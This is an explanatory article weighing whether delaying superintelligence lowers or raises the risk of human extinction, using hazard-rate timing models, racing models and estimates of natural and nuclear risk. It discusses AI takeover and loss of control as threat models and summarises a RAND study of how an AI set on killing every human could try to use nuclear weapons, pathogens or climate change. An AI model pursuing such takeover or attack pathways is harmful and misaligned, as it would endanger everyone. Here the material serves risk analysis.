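# Whether Delaying Superintelligence Raises or Lowers the Risk of Human Extinction

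## What are the two risks that a delay trades against each other?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research itself, and many scientists, legislators and company employees now want a way to slow or stop the work, often because they think a superintelligence might kill everyone. Critics of delay reply that humanity could die out from some other cause while it waits, and that a well-controlled superintelligence could remove much of that danger. A delay can therefore lower the risk of extinction from superintelligence while raising the risk of extinction from other causes.

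The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was only good at chess. The scientific community doesn't qualify either, because although it achieves more than any single scientist, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, uses a lower threshold that includes any system matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their ban would therefore take effect well before anyone reached Bostrom's threshold.

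Only an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues the aims its developers intend, would provide the protection that critics of delay hope for.

Extinction here means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of such a loss, and lasting loss of control to AI would be another. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an uninhabitable Earth would not count if humans had established comparably good settlements on other planets, since location has no moral importance in itself.

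People who quote probabilities often conflate extinction with existential catastrophe. AI researchers call their estimates "p(doom)", but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Someone who gives AI takeover a 20 percent chance and thinks half of such takeovers would leave survivors puts the chance of extinction from AI takeover at 10 percent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans.

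About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save many of them, but those deaths do not make extinction more likely. The best date for superintelligence could therefore depend on whether the aim is to prevent extinction, preserve the long-term future or save people now alive.

### Risk that builds up and risk that comes at once

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity survives any one year with probability 0.999, and survives a century with probability

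$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90 percent. Adding up the hazard over the hundred years gives the cumulative risk, here 0.1, and this sum fixes the chance of survival: $e^{-0.1}$ is also about 0.905. Ten years at this rate cost only about one percentage point. A thousand years leave a 37 percent chance of survival.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "state risk" for this kind of risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A family living on a flood plain bears a state risk because thirty years there are more dangerous than three, even if the family never does anything rash. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example. Unless someone deflects them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029.

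Step risk is the one-time risk of taking a dangerous step. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills the passenger and the passenger's two closest family members.

Superintelligence is the usual example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explains that soon after superintelligence is created, either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence exists that can prevent further ones, so the cumulative risk stops rising. This is an idealisation, because there may be a series of gradual deployments instead of a single launch. Bostrom concedes this but expects the basic trade-off to still hold. The idealisation makes the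 two kinds of risk easy to compare. A step with a 10 percent chance of extinction is as deadly as about 105 years at 0.1 percent a year.

Delay always lengthens exposure to state risk, but whether it makes a step safer depends on what happens in the meantime. In the taxi example, waiting one minute makes the jump more dangerous because the bridge is still rising, while waiting for the ship to pass makes the jump unnecessary.

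Some of the other dangers are also step risks, meaning they come from entering new conditions rather than from remaining in the present ones. McAleese includes synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology among the technologies that humanity might have to face without a superintelligence's help if AI comes late. Most existential risk seems to come from human technology and comparatively little from nature, which suggests, as noted on the EA Forum, that most of it is step risk. If so, how much danger a delay adds depends a good deal on whether the other dangerous technologies keep advancing in the meantime.

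### Four proposals that people call delay

A short pause has a fixed or naturally limited length. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked AI companies to stop for six months. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate about pausing, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. Participants were more interested in a "surgical" pause, which would come just before dangerous AI arrives and last no longer than the leaders' advantage over their nearest rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development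 before humans lose control* (2026) reported that the company wanted an agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down.

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for one now. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks people who disagree about how large the danger is were able to sign because the statement did not call for an immediate slowdown and used the word "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown".

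A halt can also last until a safety condition is met, rather than until a set date. The best-known proposal of this kind, which Bloomberg covered on 22 October 2025 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories disagree on what to call it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

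A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though it is less clear whether they want a permanent one. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

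These proposals carry very different risks. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a six-month pause adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk. A permanent ban, if it holds, avoids the step risk of superintelligence entirely but leaves humanity to face all other risks without a superintelligence's help.

### The argument from exposure

The case that delay may fail to reduce the risk of extinction has three premises.

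1. Humanity faces a significant background risk, meaning a risk of extinction from everything except superintelligence.
2. An aligned superintelligence would remove much of that risk.
3. Delay prolongs humanity's exposure to it.

Therefore delay has a cost in risk, and need not make extinction less likely overall.

Bostrom gave an early and strong version of the argument against delay in 2003. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk in any case, but the order in which it and other dangerous technologies arrive is still open. A superintelligence that arrives before advanced nanotechnology could help prevent nanotechnology's use in war or terrorism, whereas if nanotechnology arrives first, humanity has to survive the risks of both. Bostrom concluded that overall risk seemed lowest if superintelligence was built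 "as soon as possible", though with great care. The argument works if superintelligence is about equally risky whenever it is built, but if that risk falls with time, the order of arrival no longer settles whether to delay.

The three premises above support the conclusion that delay adds some risk, but they don't establish that it raises total risk. Total risk rises only if the added exposure outweighs whatever safety the delay provides.

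Alexander accepts that delay has its own risks but still favoured considering a pause. In Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that without AI people end up dead or in steep social decline within a century at more than 50 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, since most forms of social decline are not extinction. He thought a short, carefully designed pause could improve AI's prospects a lot while adding little to the risks of delay. Bostrom now holds a similar view. His 2026 paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but recommends being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. The paper evaluates timing by the life expectancy of people now alive, so it doesn't directly address whether delay raises or lowers the risk of extinction.

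Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in a 2020 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020). He argued that faster economic growth lowers the overall probability of existential catastrophe, because richer people value life more and shift resources to safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), makes the more guarded claim that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Both works concern technology in general, and applying them to superintelligence requires a further argument, because superintelligence might be unusually dangerous to hurry. Faster, Please's *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay that discusses the 2025 paper, does apply the idea to AI and presents acceleration as the solution to AI risk.

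Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* reported that Bach, a cognitive scientist, fears a failure to build AI more than he fears building it, because he thinks something is certain to cause human extinction eventually. Any constant hazard, however small, leads to that certainty. But the extinction risk from waiting ten years depends on how large the hazard is, and we can infer almost nothing about its size from the fact that extinction is certain eventually.

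### The argument from preparation

The case for delay also has three premises.

1. Building superintelligence carries a large step risk.
2. That risk falls with preparation, and preparation takes time.
3. Extinction cannot be undone, so nobody could correct a fatal mistake and try again.

Therefore delay reduces the risk of extinction.

In "Astronomical Waste", another early paper from 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays in technological development can be worth accepting, for the sake of future generations, if they lower existential risk. Among current advocates of delay, Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present understanding. Soares has also made an argument that doesn't require near-certainty. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, he observes that some experts give AI a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization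 and others give it more than 90 percent, and that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a detailed plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare featured in a podcast. Häggström and the signatories of the October 2025 statement are also on this side, though many of the signatories would presumably put the risk far lower than Soares does.

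The bridge comparison is persuasive partly because commuters are safe while they wait. People who accept the argument from exposure think humanity is not safe while it waits. Irreversibility does not settle the dispute either, since an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would also be irreversible. But it does mean that developers cannot rely on trial and error for the most dangerous step, which makes preparation more valuable.

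The six premises of this argument show that preparation lowers the step risk, but they don't show that delay lowers the total risk. Delay does that only if it cuts the step risk by more than it adds in background risk, so a person can accept all six premises and still not know whether to wait.

### The objection that the delay might never end

A delay that lasts until someone proves superintelligence is safe may never end. In a comment that thezvi quotes, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier" under the name Xerxes explained that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Without such a test, background risk would keep accumulating, and the aligned superintelligence that might reduce it would never arrive.

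A delay might also become permanent for political reasons. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", and Matthew Barnett, in the debate that Alexander reviewed, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent. Some supporters of pacing share the concern. One OpenAI employee who signed the July 2026 statement promised to fight to ensure that "we don't pause forever".

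The strength of the objection depends on the proposal. It barely applies to a six-month pause, unless governments keep renewing it. The October 2025 signatories ask for broad scientific consensus, which is a lower bar than proof, though nobody has specified how much lower. Sanders and Casar intend their ban to be permanent.

Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, openly accepts the possibility. In an email that Astral Codex Ten printed, she wrote that she and the campaign group PauseAI mostly want a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or regulation might take shape, and people would at least stay alive if alignment turned out to be impossible. That last point answers part of the objection, because if alignment is impossible, no aligned superintelligence could be built and even an endless delay gives up no protection. The objection is harder to answer if alignment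 is achievable but nobody can show that they have achieved it.

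## When does waiting lower the total risk?

Delay lowers the total risk of extinction as long as the launch gets safer faster than the background hazard builds up. Binder made this condition precise in 2021, using what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. In the model, someone chooses when to launch a superintelligence. If it turns out to be aligned, humanity is safe from then on. Otherwise, everyone dies.

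### The timing rule

Write $d$ for the background hazard rate and $r(T)$ for the step risk, the chance that a launch at time $T$ kills everyone. Humanity has to survive until $T$ and then survive the launch, so its overall chance is

$$S(T) = e^{-dT}\,(1 - r(T)).$$

Differentiating with respect to $T$ gives

$$S'(T) = e^{-dT}\left[-r'(T) - d\,(1 - r(T))\right].$$

A slightly later launch is better whenever the bracket is positive, that is, whenever

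$$\frac{-r'(T)}{1 - r(T)} > d.$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch. If that chance is 80 percent today and would be 81 percent in a year, it grows by 1.25 percent, so waiting is worthwhile unless the background hazard is about 1.25 percent a year or higher. The formula divides by $1 - r$ because background extinction makes a difference only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, so humanity has less to lose by waiting when the launch is more dangerous.

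Getting a date out of the rule takes an assumption about how $r$ falls. Suppose it falls from its present value $r_0$ at a constant proportional rate $k$, so that $r(T) = r_0 e^{-kT}$. Waiting then helps while $kr > d(1-r)$, and stops helping once the step risk has dropped to

$$r^* = \frac{d}{d+k}, \qquad \text{which takes} \qquad T^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{r_0}{r^*} \text{ years}.$$

If today's step risk is already below $r^*$, the best date is now.

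Take a step risk of 20 percent today, safety progress of 5 percent a year and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The best launch risk is 0.001/0.051, or about 2 percent, and the step risk takes about 46 years to get there. Over those 46 years humanity runs a 4.5 percent chance of dying out from something else. Adding the 2 percent launch risk for the worlds that make it that far brings the total to about 6.4 percent, against 20 percent for launching today. The inputs are illustrative, and the answer moves a lot when they change:

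| Background hazard (per year) | Safety progress (per year) | Best delay | Launch risk by then | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 46 years | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 18 years | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1% | none | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 5% | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 7.2 years | 4.8% | 11.4% |

With a background hazard of 1 percent and safety progress of 5 percent, the best delay is under four years and lowers the total risk by only about a third of a percentage point compared with launching today. Faster safety progress can shorten or lengthen the best delay. At the lower hazard, it shortens the delay because the work is finished sooner, but at the higher hazard, going from 5 to 20 percent lengthens it because waiting becomes more worthwhile.

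Whether to wait at all depends on a break-even rate of safety progress. Setting $T = 0$ in the condition gives

$$k > d\,\frac{1 - r_0}{r_0}.$$

If the step risk is 20 percent, waiting lowers the total risk at the start only if safety progress is more than 4 times the background hazard, which means more than 0.4 percent a year for a hazard of 0.1 percent. If the step risk is 50 percent, progress only has to exceed the background hazard itself. If it is 2 percent, progress has to be more than 49 times the hazard, or 4.9 percent a year. Two people can therefore agree about the background hazard and the pace of safety research but disagree about delay, because one of them puts the step risk much lower.

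The condition only compares launching now with launching slightly later, which can mislead when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the step risk stays at 20 percent for ten years and then falls to 5 percent after a breakthrough. Any delay that ends before the breakthrough slightly raises the total risk. But with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting the full ten years lowers the total risk from 20 percent to about 6 percent, so a researcher who looked only at last year's progress would launch far too early.

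### Never launching

In Binder's model, a permanent ban on superintelligence makes extinction certain eventually if the background hazard never falls below some positive level. A launch with only a 1 percent chance of success would still offer a 1 percent chance of lasting survival. Over an unlimited horizon, launching at some point therefore gives a better chance of survival than never launching, however small its chance of success.

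This is a much weaker conclusion than it sounds. It says nothing in favour of launching soon, and "eventually" may be centuries away. It does put a ceiling on useful delay. A launch today at 20 percent risk succeeds 80 percent of the time, so a later launch can't beat it if humanity has less than an 80 percent chance of lasting until then. At 0.1 percent a year the chance falls to 80 percent after

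$$\frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{0.001} \approx 223 \text{ years}.$$

Even a perfectly safe launch would not be worth a longer wait than that.

The 223-year figure also applies when the question is only whether humans will still exist at a particular date. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, never launching gives better odds of survival than launching now for dates up to about 223 years away, and worse odds after that. Never launching gives better odds than the 46-year plan only for dates less than about 66 years away. Over a century, the risk of extinction is 20 percent for launching now, about 9.5 percent for never launching and 6.4 percent for the 46-year plan.

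The claim that a ban raises the risk of extinction therefore needs to specify a time period. An advocate of a ban who considers the next fifty years and a critic who considers the next thousand could both have calculated the risk correctly.

### McAleese's accounting

In 2022, McAleese tried to estimate the quantities, including several background dangers instead of one. The calculation starts from a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence built that year would cause an existential catastrophe, a personal estimate that McAleese calls very uncertain. It then assumes that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

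McAleese compares that with risk figures from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics together pose a risk of about 0.003 percent a year. On these figures, a year of research would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. McAleese concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay for a thousand years without building up much risk.

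Waiting lowers the total risk if each year removes more risk from AI than it adds from other dangerous technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks add up to about 8 percent over the century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. If the 8 percent is spread evenly, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far below the one point a year that McAleese expects research to remove. McAleese infers that hurrying superintelligence might reduce total risk if the other technologies are riskier than AI, or becoming riskier, but either could be true while a year of waiting still removes more risk than it adds.

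Elsewhere, McAleese does make the yearly comparison, and favors speeding up if a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 percent risk. Binder's rule gives a higher threshold while the launch is still risky. If the launch has a 50 percent chance of going wrong, half of the background catastrophes happen in worlds where the launch would have failed too, so the background hazard has to exceed 2 percent a year before hurrying makes sense. The threshold drops towards 1 percent only as the chance of a failed launch approaches zero.

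The dangers may not arrive evenly, though. McAleese discusses "reordering", the strategy of building superintelligence first, which Bostrom favoured in 2003. We can use McAleese's figures to work out when this lowers the total risk. Suppose the whole 8 percent arrives on one day. Launching just before that day avoids it but means accepting whatever step risk remains, while waiting out the full 50 years of research means accepting the 8 percent. Launching early is safer only if the step risk has already fallen to about 8 percent, which takes about 42 years. If the other technologies arrive in year 20, the step risk is still 30 percent, so reordering would make the total risk much higher. McAleese prefers slowing the other dangerous technologies as well, so that people could wait without facing them unaided.

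The straight-line decline drew the sharpest criticism. A commenter on McAleese's forum post doubted that reducing the risk from 50 to 49 percent would take as long as reducing it from 2 to 1 percent. McAleese replied that diminishing returns might be offset by a growing number of researchers whose work becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, but conceded that diminishing returns might matter more and added an exponential curve to the graph. With the straight line and a constant background risk of about 0.09 percent a year, the best plan is to wait the full 50 years, for a total risk of about 4.5 percent. If the risk starts falling at the same speed but declines exponentially, the best delay is about 122 years and the total risk is over 14 percent. Both versions favour a long wait over launching at once, though the second extends Ord's figures beyond the century they cover.

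McAleese also argues that estimates within a factor of ten are good enough. That seems right for asteroids and nuclear war, where the margin is 300 to 1. But including the other technologies shrinks the margin to about 11 to 1 near the end of the wait, so a tenfold mistake about the pace of research would nearly eliminate it. Waiting also might not lower the step risk at all. McAleese thinks cheap computing hardware could let more teams build a superintelligence, including teams with no money for safety, and that a war between great powers could wreck the cooperation that safety depends on.

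### If there is no single launch date

Modeling deployment as a single launch is less useful when AI is deployed gradually and the danger grows with the time spent at each stage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) spreads the hazard over a takeoff period, the months in which AI passes through its most dangerous range of capability. Slowing down during this period means developers know more about safety when they reach the next stage, but it also exposes everyone to the present stage for longer.

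Which effect is larger depends on how short the takeoff is. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total risk in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and getting through it faster avoids more risk. In a scenario where labs devote half their effort to research, the exposure effect is 6.4 percent a month for a nine-month takeoff and 2.6 percent for an eighteen-month one. The knowledge effect is near 11 percent in both. Slowing down is therefore better in both cases, by 4.6 points in the nine-month takeoff and 8.2 points in the eighteen-month one.

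Binder's formula can account for part of this. If people keep using dangerous AI systems during a pause, the hazard from those systems belongs in $d$ along with the hazards from pandemics and war. Suppose the systems add 3 percentage points a year to a background hazard of 0.1 percent, and that an aligned superintelligence would remove both. The break-even rate of safety progress then rises from 0.4 to 12.4 percent a year at a step risk of 20 percent. A pause that begins before anyone has built such systems, or that switches them off, avoids this added hazard.

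One drawback of pausing early is that the best safety research may need strong models to work with. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows for this possibility, and also for safety knowledge that loses its value as models change. The timing of a pause can matter as much as its length, but a formula with a single launch date cannot represent that timing.

### If the background hazard changes

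Few people believe the hazard is constant. Suppose instead that it starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every twenty years as dangerous technologies spread. With a step risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the best delay is about 28 years, down from 46 under a constant hazard, and the lowest achievable total risk is about 9.3 percent, up from 6.4. Waiting is still far better than launching at once, which carries a 20 percent risk.

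If the annual hazard without superintelligence starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.1 over all future time, which gives humanity about a 90 percent chance of surviving forever without superintelligence. It then no longer follows that any launch is safer than none over a long enough horizon. Never launching would be safer on every horizon than launching today with a 20 percent risk. Launching after about 58 years would be safer still, with a total risk of 5.4 percent.

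The case against permanent bans therefore depends heavily on the claim that humanity can't make itself safe without superintelligence. Even a small hazard is enough for the argument if it persists, but a larger one is not if people could bring it under control within a century or two.

### If success leaves some danger behind

Binder and McAleese both let an aligned superintelligence end all other existential risk, or nearly all of it. If it lowers the background hazard only from $d$ to some smaller value $d_1$, then the chance of surviving to a distant date $H$ is

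$$e^{-dT}\,(1-r(T))\,e^{-d_1(H-T)},$$

and the condition for waiting becomes

$$\frac{-r'(T)}{1 - r(T)} > d - d_1.$$

The best delay depends on how much of the hazard an aligned superintelligence would remove. If it removed only half of a 0.1 percent hazard, the best delay would rise from 46 to 60 years. If it removed none, there would be no reason to hurry for the sake of survival. If it added to the hazard, even a perfectly aligned launch would make extinction more likely.

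Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists what would have to go right for aligned AI to bring existential risk down to very low levels and keep it there. The AI must be capable enough to deal with the other dangers, including unforeseen ones, and must stop anyone from deploying a misaligned rival later. It must also stay aligned indefinitely and never come under the control of bad actors. Bernard notes that developers might have to give up some capability to make an AI safe, which would leave it less able to protect people, and that stopping people from using engineered pathogens could require more surveillance than the public would accept. The conditions are probably correlated, since an AI that can handle pandemics can probably also handle rival AIs. They're also stricter than the argument from exposure requires, because that argument only needs superintelligence to remove a good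 part of the hazard.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that could end humanity, possibly including engineered viruses and mirror-image bacteria. A superintelligence that speeds up science might find in a few years recipes that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. Aligning one system doesn't help if other people can build or modify another. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model for a few hundred dollars made it give far more help with pandemic agents.

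When a commenter questioned the same assumption, McAleese replied that low risk follows almost by definition, because an aligned system is not itself a threat and a superintelligent one should be powerful enough to deal with other threats. The protection therefore comes from the system's power over everyone else. This argument may hold if a single aligned system has a commanding lead. That is much less obvious if several governments and companies have comparable systems, or if, as another commenter suggested, a government whose interests conflict with the first superintelligence goes to war to stop it. Nielsen doesn't claim to know that a recipe for ruin exists, and he grants that screening of biological materials, policing and the help of superintelligence itself could hold the danger down for a while. The size of $d - d_1$ remains very uncertain, and it would be a mistake to put the whole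 background hazard into the formula by default.

### If several developers decide

The rule tells a single planner when to launch. A developer with competitors faces a different calculation, because stopping its own work may just hand the launch to someone else. Let $p = 1 - r$ be the careful developer's chance of a safe launch, let $p_R$ be a rival's, and suppose the rival launches first with probability $q$ per year. Waiting now helps only if

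$$\frac{p'}{p} > d + q\,\frac{p - p_R}{p}.$$

The new term is zero if the rival is equally careful. Suppose instead that the careful developer's launch risk is 10 percent and falls each year by 5 percent of its current level, while the rival's stays at 30 percent and the rival has a 20 percent chance per year of launching first. The left side is then about 0.6 percent. With no rival and a background hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting is clearly right. The rival adds 4.4 percentage points to the right side, which makes waiting alone clearly wrong. Waiting would be right again if an agreement stopped both developers, so someone can consistently support a joint pause and oppose a unilateral one.

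Developers may also base the decision on their own risk of destruction rather than humanity's. With safety progress of 5 percent a year, a government that sees a 1 percent annual risk of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of up to 16.7 percent. Humanity as a whole faces an annual risk of 0.1 percent, so it should wait until the launch risk falls to 2 percent. In Binder's model, better safety techniques can therefore occasionally backfire. Lowering the launch risk from 20 to 15 percent would lead such a government to launch, while a planner acting for everyone would keep waiting.

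Economists have built several models of how far competition pushes developers. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they choose to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the hazard of a disaster that wipes out both depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Each firm weighs the proportional gain in profit from going further against that hazard. Binder's comparison has the same form, with safety in place of profit. Even when each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped, the two push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If firms take long enough to learn of a stop, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

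In a version of the model where both firms would prefer to stop together, but each suspects that the other might never stop, they always race to disaster when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The model can't identify the best launch date, because it leaves out safety progress and background risk and assumes that the danger ends only once both firms have stopped. It does support the narrower point that private incentives can lead firms to stop well after the date a single planner would choose.

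Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a compatible result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them succeeds. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competing states and assumes, much as Binder does, that more research time makes alignment more likely, with diminishing returns. It leaves the best deployment date to future work.

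In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, removing the contest between labs closes 91 to 92 percent of the gap between racing and coordinated development, regardless of takeoff length. The share falls to 65 or 66 percent when averaged over the possible orders of removing the causes of racing.

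## How likely is extinction without superintelligence?

The examples of the timing rule mostly assumed a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. That is close to what Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply, but some forecasters with good track records would put it ten or even eighty times lower. There is little data on most causes of extinction, except for natural ones, which humanity has a long record of surviving.

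### Natural causes

Humans have survived asteroids, eruptions and diseases for about 200,000 years, so the yearly chance that nature wipes them out can't be very high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this record to estimate an upper limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the risk were constant at about 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they treat any higher rate as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, and they think the true rate is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the likely upper limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

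Only survivors can do this calculation, so a species that faced a high risk of extinction and got lucky could wrongly conclude from its long past that the risk was low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found that it usually weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly be ones that developed it quickly, so they would have a short past. This reasoning fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to appear. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

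Estimates based on other species depend less on whether humans have survived by luck. Higher estimates of mammal extinction rates imply that a species lasts about 560,000 years on average, and a typical species of early human lasted 620,000 to 970,000 years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, occurring once every 17,000 years. However, human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years.

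These rates are far too low to justify hurrying. Over ten years, natural risks add at most 0.07 percentage points to the chance of extinction on the loosest bound and about 0.001 on the tightest. If the transition to superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, waiting would be worthwhile even on the loosest bound, provided safety progress reduced that risk by more than 0.03 percent of its value each year.

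The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, relays an objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans did not, so an old hazard could now do more damage. The objection is fair, but for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

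Human-made dangers have no such record. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their highest upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and the actual risk depends heavily on whether a nuclear war could kill everyone.

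### What could kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work out how an AI trying to kill every human could do it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. Their lead scientist, Michael Vermeer, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The study also helps in judging dangers that don't involve AI, because a deliberate attempt is close to the worst case. If a determined attacker couldn't kill everyone with a particular weapon, an accident or an ordinary war probably couldn't either.

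Nuclear war seems unlikely to cause extinction. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and fires in the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. A 2025 National Academies report recounts studies from the 1980s warning that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and disrupt farming worldwide for several years, an effect known as nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, but another group of modellers expects much less soot. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would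 Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the National Academies committee thought the causal pathways were too complex for high confidence in any particular war scenario. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* cites work suggesting that fast, large-scale intervention could prevent the famine, though crop models are poorly suited to such conditions and even a smaller war would severely disrupt trade.

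Still, 5 billion deaths would leave around 3 billion people alive. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* bases its argument on present arsenals, and concedes that the danger could grow considerably if countries built more weapons or different ones. The world had over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

Pandemics are more worrying, but a natural one would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how that could happen. Epidemics that followed European contact killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas but did not wipe it out. Vermeer notes that a pathogen with 99.99 percent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

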